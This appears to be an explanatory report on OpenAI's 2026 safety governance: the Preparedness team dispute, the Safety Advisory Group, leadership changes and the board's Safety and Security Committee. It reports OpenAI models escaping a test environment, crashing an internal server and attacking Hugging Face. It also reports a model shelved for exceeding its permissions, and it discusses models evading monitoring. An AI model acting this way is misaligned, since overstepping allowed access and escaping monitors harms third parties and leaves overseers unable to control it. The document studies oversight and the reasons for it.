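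Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment on X on 3 February 2026, about five weeks after the advertisement drew attention. Indian outlets give the date as 4 February, probably because of time zones. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that Scandinaro had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic.

According to Mint's summary of his LinkedIn profile, he was a member of the technical staff at Anthropic from May 2025 to February 2026. Before that he spent two years and eight months as a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic data (training material that models generate) for its Gemini models. That was the longest job with dates on the profile, and it was not a safety role. He had also worked at the data company Palantir, the game-software company Unity Technologies, and Everyday Robots. Altman called him "by far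 the best candidate I have met, anywhere".

The advertised base pay was up to $555,000 a year. Mint rounds this to $550,000 and adds that the offer included shares in the company. The Hans India presents the maximum as a starting salary. His actual pay is not public. The shares matter more to his independence than the salary, because a head who recommends delaying a valuable model may lower the value of his own shares. OpenAI employees with shares generally face the same conflict, but few are responsible for making that recommendation.

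Altman also said he looked forward to working with Scandinaro "to make the changes we will need across our entire company". This suggested that Scandinaro would have the chief executive's backing in dealing with other teams, and so more influence than the framework gives the post. But the statement gave him no new formal power, and Altman did not specify the changes, so outsiders cannot check whether they happened.

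Scandinaro wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, OpenAI had just disclosed that a new coding model had received a High rating for cybersecurity, which he is unlikely to have influenced.

The June 2026 recruitment notice is the best source on the team under him. In it, OpenAI sought people to prepare for faster AI development that might end in *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems, which then do the same. The Preparedness team was therefore already working on this problem before Scandinaro reportedly made it his main job.

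### The dispute over the team

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety work. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over his role. In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after learning that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

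The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports secondhand that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cyber, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. It also reports that Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness as a whole for almost six months, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

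OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. It told The Next Web that it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat received the same statement word for word (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. When The Next Web added the denial on 18 August, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

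The two accounts overlap a good deal. In both, different people lead the work on different dangers, and neither describes the work as ending. OpenAI also accepts that it restructured. Greg Brockman, its president, said the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, gives the explanation that OpenAI was tidying up the organisation.

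They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists as a unit. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a team. OpenAI could consider three leaders who share a manager and a team name to be a team, while a former member could consider that team disbanded. It would be more useful to know whether anyone below the head of safety is still responsible for combining the findings on all three dangers, which is unclear from OpenAI's statement.

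OpenAI says the senior people who judge critical risks report to the head of safety. If so, The Next Web was at least misleading when it wrote that these judgements now rested with senior people in the teams "shipping the product". The article also wrongly credits the old team with owning the decision that a model had reached a critical level, which it did not own under either version of the framework. However, if Chen's report is right, safety staff and the researchers who build the models now report through separate lines to the same executive.

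### Does one team need to see everything?

There is a reasonable case for dividing the work. Colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and the team may not understand the newest models as well as the people who built them. The Next Web points out that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for this reason. A biologist who works beside the people training a model might notice a worrying result weeks before it reached a formal report.

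The main counterargument is that the dangers interact. OpenAI noted this in 2023 and gave an example in version 2 of the framework. A model with strong cyber skills that can also act for long periods without direction might break out of its test environment or evade monitoring. OpenAI warned that this could compromise its ability to track "all other risks". A biology test result is less reliable if the model can interfere with the monitoring, so the biology lead needs to know what the cyber lead has found. The attack on Hugging Face came close to this case, since the models had escaped a test environment.

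OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers who want that capacity for training have a reason to resist the monitoring. One head who speaks for all three areas may be better placed to secure computing power for safeguards than three specialists who each ask for a share.

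Events since the split don't settle the question. In early August OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its cyber abilities, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. It acted cautiously here after the team had reportedly ended, much as it had rated ChatGPT agent cautiously during the vacancy. The Next Web notes that OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. Staff who had worked under Scandinaro until a few weeks before may have done most of the testing, in which case the old arrangement would deserve most of the credit.

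Some critics see this reorganisation as part of a pattern, since OpenAI had earlier broken up its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment before leaving in 2024, told the *Financial Times* that the company was neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. His criticism deserves attention because he held a senior position, but he had left two years before this reorganisation.

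### Whether Scandinaro keeps the title

OpenAI has not publicly said that Scandinaro stopped being Head of Preparedness, and no successor is known. The Next Web refers to him in the past tense as the person who "ran preparedness". OpenAI's statement mentions neither him nor the title.

Its description of who reports to whom suggests that the post has at least changed. If the leaders for cyber, biology and self-improvement all report directly to Jain, there is no head of Preparedness between them, and Scandinaro would be one of the three, responsible only for self-improvement. But companies often say that people "report to" an executive when there is another manager in between, so he could still have the title and responsibility for all of Preparedness. The press accounts of his narrower work make this less likely, though they all seem to be based on one or two original reports.

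OpenAI's later publications add little evidence about who holds the post. In its November account of how it reviews models, OpenAI names the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee as the bodies that may review or oversee its determinations. That sentence doesn't mention a head of Preparedness, but this proves little, because version 2 of the framework doesn't mention the post either, and OpenAI advertised it eight months after that version. Scandinaro is best described as the last known holder, and his responsibility for the whole field probably ended in late July 2026.

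A new version of the framework could settle the matter by stating who prepares the evidence. In June, the Preparedness team's duties included keeping the framework up to date. OpenAI was rewriting it by 18 August, a few weeks after the reported split, but it is not publicly known who was doing the work. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The rewrite was still under way two weeks before OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

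## OpenAI's safety systems heads and Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's head of safety systems leads staff who test models and work on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of senior employees, reviews the evidence and advises management on whether a model is safe enough to release. Three people have led safety systems since at least May 2024: Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke and Saachi Jain. When Jain took over from Heidecke in July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president who also has research duties.

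The head of safety systems has a limited role in the Preparedness Framework. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader". OpenAI gives that leader no separate power to approve or block a release, but the post counts as a designated safety decision role because the framework includes it in oversight.

### From test results to a decision

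Before there is a model to test, the SAG approves the threat models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to mass harm. OpenAI uses these to set its danger thresholds. The group also makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. This may be its most important power, because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report.

For each covered model, the group reads the Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, considering both the test scores and how reliable the tests are. If it decides the model has, it reads the Safeguards Report and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. The group takes into account the risk that other developers' models already pose, and it can ask independent experts for an opinion.

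The group can approve a release, ask for more work on it, or propose different release conditions, such as limiting access to trusted customers. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This makes sense when a small fix is enough, but it gives members little encouragement to recommend cancelling a launch.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so its members cannot delay a decision by withholding their advice.

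OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. This addresses an old complaint from a former employee, who told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, that safety procedures had been so "siloed" that staff could not tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model, but not what the group advised, so outsiders cannot tell whether management has ever overruled the group.

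### Who sits on the group

OpenAI's management appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, which management can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group can give advice even when its members disagree.

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI dropped its earlier promise to consult the board about these appointments. The short terms bring in fresh views, but they also let management drop an awkward member by not renewing the appointment. OpenAI has never presented the group as independent of management. In a progress report for the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) called it "a cross-functional body", which describes its range of expertise.

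OpenAI does not name the Safety Advisory Group's members in the framework. The only chair it is known to have named is Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years as of April 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete that month that she had led the group for two months, so she probably became chair around February. It is not publicly known who chaired the group before her.

The spokesperson described Agarwal as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions on which protections a model needed. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had recently left the post of head of Preparedness, so Agarwal was the most senior person publicly associated with the framework's day-to-day operation. She had more practical influence than the word "advisory" suggests, though she could not stop a release.

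A one-year term that began in February 2025 would have ended in early 2026, and OpenAI may then have reappointed Agarwal or chosen someone else. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that she left the company in July 2026 and describes her as a former leader of AI safety teams, not as chair of the SAG. Her successor as chair is also unknown. If she was still chair in July, OpenAI lost the heads of both its advisory group and safety systems that month.

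### Weng, Heidecke and Jain

| Head of safety systems | Term | Earlier post | Other post held at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilian Weng | In post by May 2024; left OpenAI in November 2024 | Unconfirmed | Seat on the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | AI safety analyst at OpenAI, from 2021 | None known |
| Saachi Jain | From July 2026, at first as interim head | Leader of safety teams at OpenAI | None known |

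Weng was head of safety systems when OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) reports that she joined the committee alongside Sam Altman, three other directors and four other senior employees. She therefore sat on a body that oversaw decisions her own staff had helped to prepare. After leaving OpenAI, she joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

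Sources differ on when Heidecke took over. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he became head when Weng left the company, which would mean November 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that he had held the post for two years by July 2026, which would mean he started in mid-2024. The "two years" may be rounded, or Weng may have moved to another post at OpenAI a few months before she left.

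Heidecke had risen from analyst to head of safety systems in about three years. His work covered aligning models with human intentions, testing for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules. He led safety systems throughout the ten months when OpenAI had no named head of Preparedness. OpenAI's December 2025 advertisement for the Preparedness job placed it inside the safety organisation, so Dylan Scandinaro, who got the job, probably worked under Heidecke.

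Heidecke told staff in early July 2026 that he was leaving. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentator's newsletter and so a fairly weak source, dates his departure to the end of that month. He may have belonged to the SAG, since OpenAI describes its members as internal safety leaders, but this is unconfirmed.

Jain took over as interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. About five weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI denied having disbanded its Preparedness team, and a spokesperson called her "our head of safety" in a statement to The Next Web. OpenAI may have made her appointment permanent by then, or the spokesperson may have just shortened the title. The reporting lines described in that statement put her in charge of all three dangers the framework tracks.

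### The July 2026 merger

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the merger in a memo to staff, which Wired reported on 10 July. Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. The safety teams, which had reported to Heidecke, now report to Jain. Jain reports to Glaese, and according to the newsletter, Glaese reports to Chen.

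It is unclear how much this changed, because Heidecke's own reporting line is unconfirmed. The Next Web calls Glaese's role newly created, but also says this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If Heidecke already reported to a research executive, the merger mainly added a layer of management between the safety head and the top of the company. If he reported to Altman, his successor lacked the direct access he had to the person who makes the final decision on releases.

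Chen gave two reasons. He wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that this had shortened release cycles, and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. He said in a statement to Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Suppose, to illustrate his argument, that a model starts regularly ignoring limits on what it may do halfway through training. Safety staff who work with the researchers could notice within days and ask for a change to the training. A separate team might first see the model a few weeks before launch, when retraining would be expensive and the only options left might be to add a filter or delay the release. As release cycles shorten, late discoveries become more common and leave less time to deal with them.

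Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent than one that reports separately, and has less leverage to delay or block a product. In the same example, Glaese's safety staff might ask for two weeks of retraining that would put her researchers behind schedule. She would have to choose between two groups she manages, and the dispute might never reach Altman or the board. If the groups had separate managers, the disagreement would be more likely to go higher up and leave a record.

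The critics' point is sound, though Glaese runs neither the product business nor research as a whole, which is Chen's job. On the day of the Wired report, CNBC reported that OpenAI president Greg Brockman was taking over the ChatGPT business, according to PYMNTS. The merger therefore brought safety closer to the people who build the models than to those who sell them. Researchers can still have strong reasons to want a launch, since it puts their work into use and frees them to work on the next model.

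OpenAI broke no written rule by merging the teams, because version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not require the safety head to report to someone outside research. But the merger made it less clear who the framework means by the "safety organization leader" who partners with the SAG, which could now be Jain or Glaese. If it is Glaese, a research executive helps oversee the safety process. Glaese also manages any SAG member who works in the safety teams, and Chen is above her.

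Other people left OpenAI at about the same time. Gizmodo reported that Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had resigned four days before its report on Heidecke, and Axios reported in August that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Neither held a designated safety decision role, but Glaese and Jain were taking over while people who knew how OpenAI had made earlier decisions were leaving.

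### The first tests: Hugging Face and Astra

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models is better evidence about the old arrangement than the new one, because it happened so close to the merger. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The critics can point out that a wrong guess about a model's abilities left a safeguard off, and that a more independent safety team might have insisted on monitoring regardless of what the researchers expected. Chen can answer that the failure happened even though OpenAI had a head of safety systems who was not also in charge of research.

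OpenAI made its first major judgement under the new structure four weeks after the news of the merger. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, concerned Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It applied new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools from the same day.

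This was fast, which was one of the things Chen had promised. Under version 2 of the framework, the SAG can fast-track reports in urgent cases, and its chair coordinates the immediate response with management. OpenAI may have used the fast track here, but Agarwal had left in July, so it is unknown who would have been the chair that night.

The protections that followed also directly disrupted research. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and held back its largest planned training run. It made the new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as one called Sol. The system checks every token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

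An executive in charge of both research and safety can order researchers to accept a drawback like this, while a separate safety head would have to persuade someone else to give that order. The same executive could just as easily have decided that the drawback was too serious. The roles of Glaese and Jain in the decision are not known.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest danger rating it had ever given a model. It had already settled on stronger safeguards for the release, and it began giving selected customers access only two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. The framework allows a release at this level if the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI had by then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence and testing. The SAG's advice on the safeguards would show whether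 its members were comfortable with that timetable.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says OpenAI shelved the release because in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do.

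This is the best evidence against a strong version of the critics' argument, in which the safety team has no leverage. Less than three months after the merger, unfavorable test results for a major model reached the people in charge and led them to give up a planned launch.

This case is weaker evidence for Chen's argument. He had promised that safety staff would shape models earlier, but OpenAI stopped this model about a month before its planned release. A final check before launch would also have stopped it. If safety staff had spotted the problem during training and asked for changes, their requests either failed or came too late.

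OpenAI may also have had little choice under its own rules. Once a model reaches the High level in cyber, the framework requires protection against harm the model might cause on its own initiative, as well as against misuse by people. One way for staff to argue that a model is unlikely to cause such harm on its own is to show that it consistently follows instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra was the successor to a model at the Critical level, and a tendency to exceed its permissions would badly weaken that argument. If so, the decision shows that OpenAI followed the framework, but not that anyone went beyond it.

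Jain's role in the decision is unconfirmed. As head of safety, she was probably responsible for at least some of the tests and may have recommended stopping the release. She may also have wanted to stop it earlier, or preferred a limited release that her superiors rejected. The SAG's advice is not public, and it is unclear whether Altman made the final decision himself or left it to someone he had designated.

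The decision was also easier than some that OpenAI may face. A model that exceeds its permissions is both dangerous and a poor product, since businesses don't want software that does things they haven't approved. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing, and 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation into the company. Another incident like the attack on Hugging Face would have been very damaging. Because safety and commercial interests favored the same choice, the decision is weak evidence of what Glaese would do if a model were popular with customers and its dangers were harder for them to see.

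The downside of waiting was also limited, because OpenAI held back only one model of the 6.1 series. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI went on to release other 6.1 models. Its *Safety* news page lists a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra dated 26 October, and by 10 November the company was also promoting GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Since October 2026

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in October that he had quit after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, saying that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and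 security practices.

Robinson criticizes the premise of the merger. Chen treated faster releases as a fact that safety staff had to adapt to, while Robinson thinks the pace itself is the danger. If he is right, moving safety staff closer to the researchers would help them keep up without giving them more time to think. His view deserves weight because he knew the launch process well. But he spent nearly all of his time at OpenAI before the merger, so his account is better evidence of a long-standing problem than of the merger's effects.

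The pace did not obviously slow after he left. Between 7 October and 5 November, OpenAI published a safety update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the report on GPT-6.1 Terra, and an announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. These may have been smaller changes that needed less review than a new flagship model, and the number of publications doesn't measure how carefully staff tested each model.

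Jain is the last known head of safety, and OpenAI is not known to have announced a permanent appointment or a new SAG chair. OpenAI was writing a new Preparedness Framework in August, but it does not appear among the safety posts the company published between 7 October and 9 November.

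## The chairs and members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee that oversees the executives who receive the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Bret Taylor chaired it for its first few months in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since. At first it could only make recommendations, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. It gained the power to delay releases when Altman left. In October 2025, OpenAI confirmed the committee's powers in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

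### Taylor's advisory committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and recommend improvements to the full board. Bret Taylor, who also chaired the full board, led the committee with fellow directors Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI's announcement also named five employees as members: Aleksander Mądry, Lilian Weng, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, head of alignment science John Schulman and head of security Matt Knight.

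Six of the nine founding members therefore worked for OpenAI, five of them under Altman, so Mądry and Weng were not the only members overseeing their own work. At this stage the committee only made recommendations, which went to a board on which Altman also sat.

Two more directors joined over the summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, in June, and Kolter on 8 August.

### Kolter's oversight committee

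The committee changed on 16 September 2024, when OpenAI published the results of the 90-day review. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became "an independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer on it. Taylor had chaired the committee for less than four months and continued to chair the full board.

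Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, suggests that OpenAI removed Altman from the committee to address concerns about conflicts of interest. OpenAI did not give that reason in its announcement, but it is likely, since the committee was about to start overseeing launches that he approved.

Company leaders now had to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee would receive regular reports on models already in use. It would also approve a new safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches". The committee had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

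OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether the committee could use its new power to delay a launch alone, or needed the support of the full board, which included Altman. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including having the authority to delay them.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The 2025 agreements resolved that question in the committee's favour. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later built a business that the nonprofit controlled. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, reviewed the plan for about a year and secured a different structure.

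OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, now runs the business. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) puts the Foundation's stake in the company at about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time.

The SSC belongs to the Foundation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), its chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. Kolter therefore votes on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), he has "full observation rights" at the company, so he can attend every meeting of its board and board committees. He also receives all the information that the company's directors regularly get, and any additional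 information they get about safety and security. These rights don't extend to staff meetings where a problem might first come up, so they help him only with matters that management takes to the directors.

The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is below the company's risk thresholds. Suppose a chatbot scores low on biology, cyber and self-improvement, the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks, but tests suggest that it worsens delusions in vulnerable users. The framework would allow the release, but the committee could stop it. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes Kolter as saying that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and he gives mental health as an example.

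It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. The agreements let it oversee model development as well as deployment, but they explicitly give it the power to halt only releases. California also required the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The decision to continue a dangerous training run could well be such an action, but the contract is not public, and OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security". The committee's power over training matters because a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development.

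When they decide on safety and security, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The Foundation is a large stockholder, so the committee may not consider how much a delay would cost the Foundation. The rule is hard to enforce because a director who wants a launch for commercial reasons can usually argue that the launch also serves the mission.

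### What the agreements say about independence

Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they can't be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides who meets this standard.

The standard does not apply to Kolter, because he is not on the company's board. It also doesn't require any particular committee member to be independent, since only a majority of the company's directors have to be. The only structural condition on the committee itself is that its chair not sit on the company's board. The other members may sit on both boards, provided the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train them annually on their duties to each.

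The California agreement doesn't specify who appoints or removes the committee's members. OpenAI promised that the committee would keep its power to halt releases, so taking that power away would break the agreement, and California could take the dispute to court. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of other material changes to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission to make them.

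The committee has more direct power over a launch than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which acts mainly by choosing directors. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

### The members and their other posts

| Member | Time on the committee | Other posts |
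|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair, May to September 2024 | Chair of OpenAI's board; now chairs both boards |
| Sam Altman | May to September 2024 | Chief executive and director of OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | From May 2024 | OpenAI director; chief executive of Quora |
| Nicole Seligman | From May 2024 | OpenAI director; formerly general counsel of Sony |
| Paul Nakasone | From June 2024 | OpenAI director; formerly head of US Cyber Command |
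| Zico Kolter | From August 2024; chair from September 2024 | Carnegie Mellon professor; in 2024, also posts at Bosch and Gray Swan |
| Paul Christiano | From September 2026 | Adviser at a US government AI centre |

The committee still had four members in November 2025. O'Brien reported that month that Kolter's three colleagues all sat on the OpenAI board and that Nakasone was one of them. The other two were probably D'Angelo and Seligman, but OpenAI is not known to have published a full list since 2024.

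When Kolter joined, OpenAI (2024) described him as head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, Chief Expert at the engineering company Bosch, and Chief Technical Advisor at Gray Swan, a start-up specialising in AI safety and security. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* lists the same posts. O'Brien confirms that he still headed the department in late 2025, but it is unclear whether he still works with Bosch or Gray Swan.

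The university post probably makes him more independent, because he has a career to return to if he falls out with OpenAI. He also knows the subject well. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search could find ways around the safeguards of large language models.

Kolter's most obvious possible conflict of interest is Gray Swan, an AI safety and security company that he advises. OpenAI is a natural customer for Gray Swan, though it is unconfirmed whether the two do business. If they did, Kolter would be advising one of OpenAI's suppliers while deciding whether OpenAI could release its products. A Gray Swan contract with one of OpenAI's competitors could also cause a problem, since a delay at OpenAI might help that competitor.

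D'Angelo has a conflict of interest through his company, Quora. In 2023 Quora launched Poe, an app that gives people access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, so a decision to delay an OpenAI model could affect what Quora can sell. OpenAI described Nakasone and Seligman by jobs they had already left, so its announcements don't show whether either has a current job that could cause a conflict.

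The California agreement requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but sets no recusal rule for the committee, and according to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy. So if Gray Swan bid for work from OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether Kolter would have to declare it, step aside from some decisions or give up one of the roles. OpenAI has been more open about its outside "embedded assessors", publishing a section on their conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026).

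### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano, whose work shaped Anthropic's first scaling policy, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

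In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and called these estimates subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and said that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

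According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is also a senior technical adviser at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he has worked on evaluating frontier models. Without a recusal, he could have helped the government test OpenAI's models while overseeing their release.

According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, in his government role he will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Without the recusal from model evaluations, he might test the models of OpenAI's competitors.

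The recusal covers the most direct conflicts, but it is unclear whether he would also step aside from general work on safety standards, which could affect OpenAI without being specifically about it. He may also have learned things about OpenAI's competitors in his past work at the centre, and recusal can't remove that knowledge. The recusal applies only to his government role, and the Foundation did not say whether he would step aside when the SSC discusses CAISI's findings about an OpenAI model. The public is also worse off because the centre can no longer use one of its most experienced people to evaluate any model.

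Christiano's appointment also affects OpenAI's promise to the attorneys general that, by late October 2026, a director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain's September review, which does not take account of Christiano, noted that OpenAI did not yet have one. Delaware's condition requires two such directors, including the chair, and Christiano fits it because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

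California's slightly different wording calls for at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano counts if "current" means on the board at the deadline. If it means on the board in October 2025, when OpenAI signed the agreement, he doesn't count, and one of the existing directors would have to leave the company's board. The first reading seems more natural, since the purpose is to have a second director without duties to the company.

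### Known uses of the committee's powers

Kolter would not tell O'Brien in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. But in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which had also delayed the model. He reported no pushback.

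Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its powers, since he gave it under oath. How much the delays mattered is harder to judge, because the models involved, the dates and the lengths of the delays are not public. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays management could easily accept.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much harder test for the committee because it came from an internal evaluation rather than a release. Not For Private Gain describes the warnings that preceded it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within a week.

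It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings. The briefings OpenAI described in 2024 covered major releases and models already in use, so a committee relying on them might not have heard about a problem in an internal test. If it did hear, it might have used its approval right to keep the evaluations stopped, depending on the contract's wording.

After the incident, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing it with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The committee may have pressed for a more thorough investigation, but the spokesperson didn't explain in the statement what its oversight involved.

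The SSC's role in the decisions that followed is also unclear. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, it voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It is not known whether OpenAI consulted the SSC first, or whether it did so before the two-week pause in some training that Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. OpenAI said that the new security controls had come at "great cost", so if the committee asked for them, this would be its most expensive known intervention.

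The release of GPT-6 Astra in early September might show more about the committee than any of the pauses. OpenAI had just rated the model Critical, so releasing it was a safety decision by almost any definition. If the approval right works as the California agreement describes, the committee should have approved the release, or at least had the chance to refuse it. OpenAI is not known to have published the committee's decision.

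Christiano had joined by September, when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International reports that OpenAI also notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. These steps are consistent with his view that developers should slow down when necessary, but no public information connects him or the committee to them.

### Members who sit on both boards

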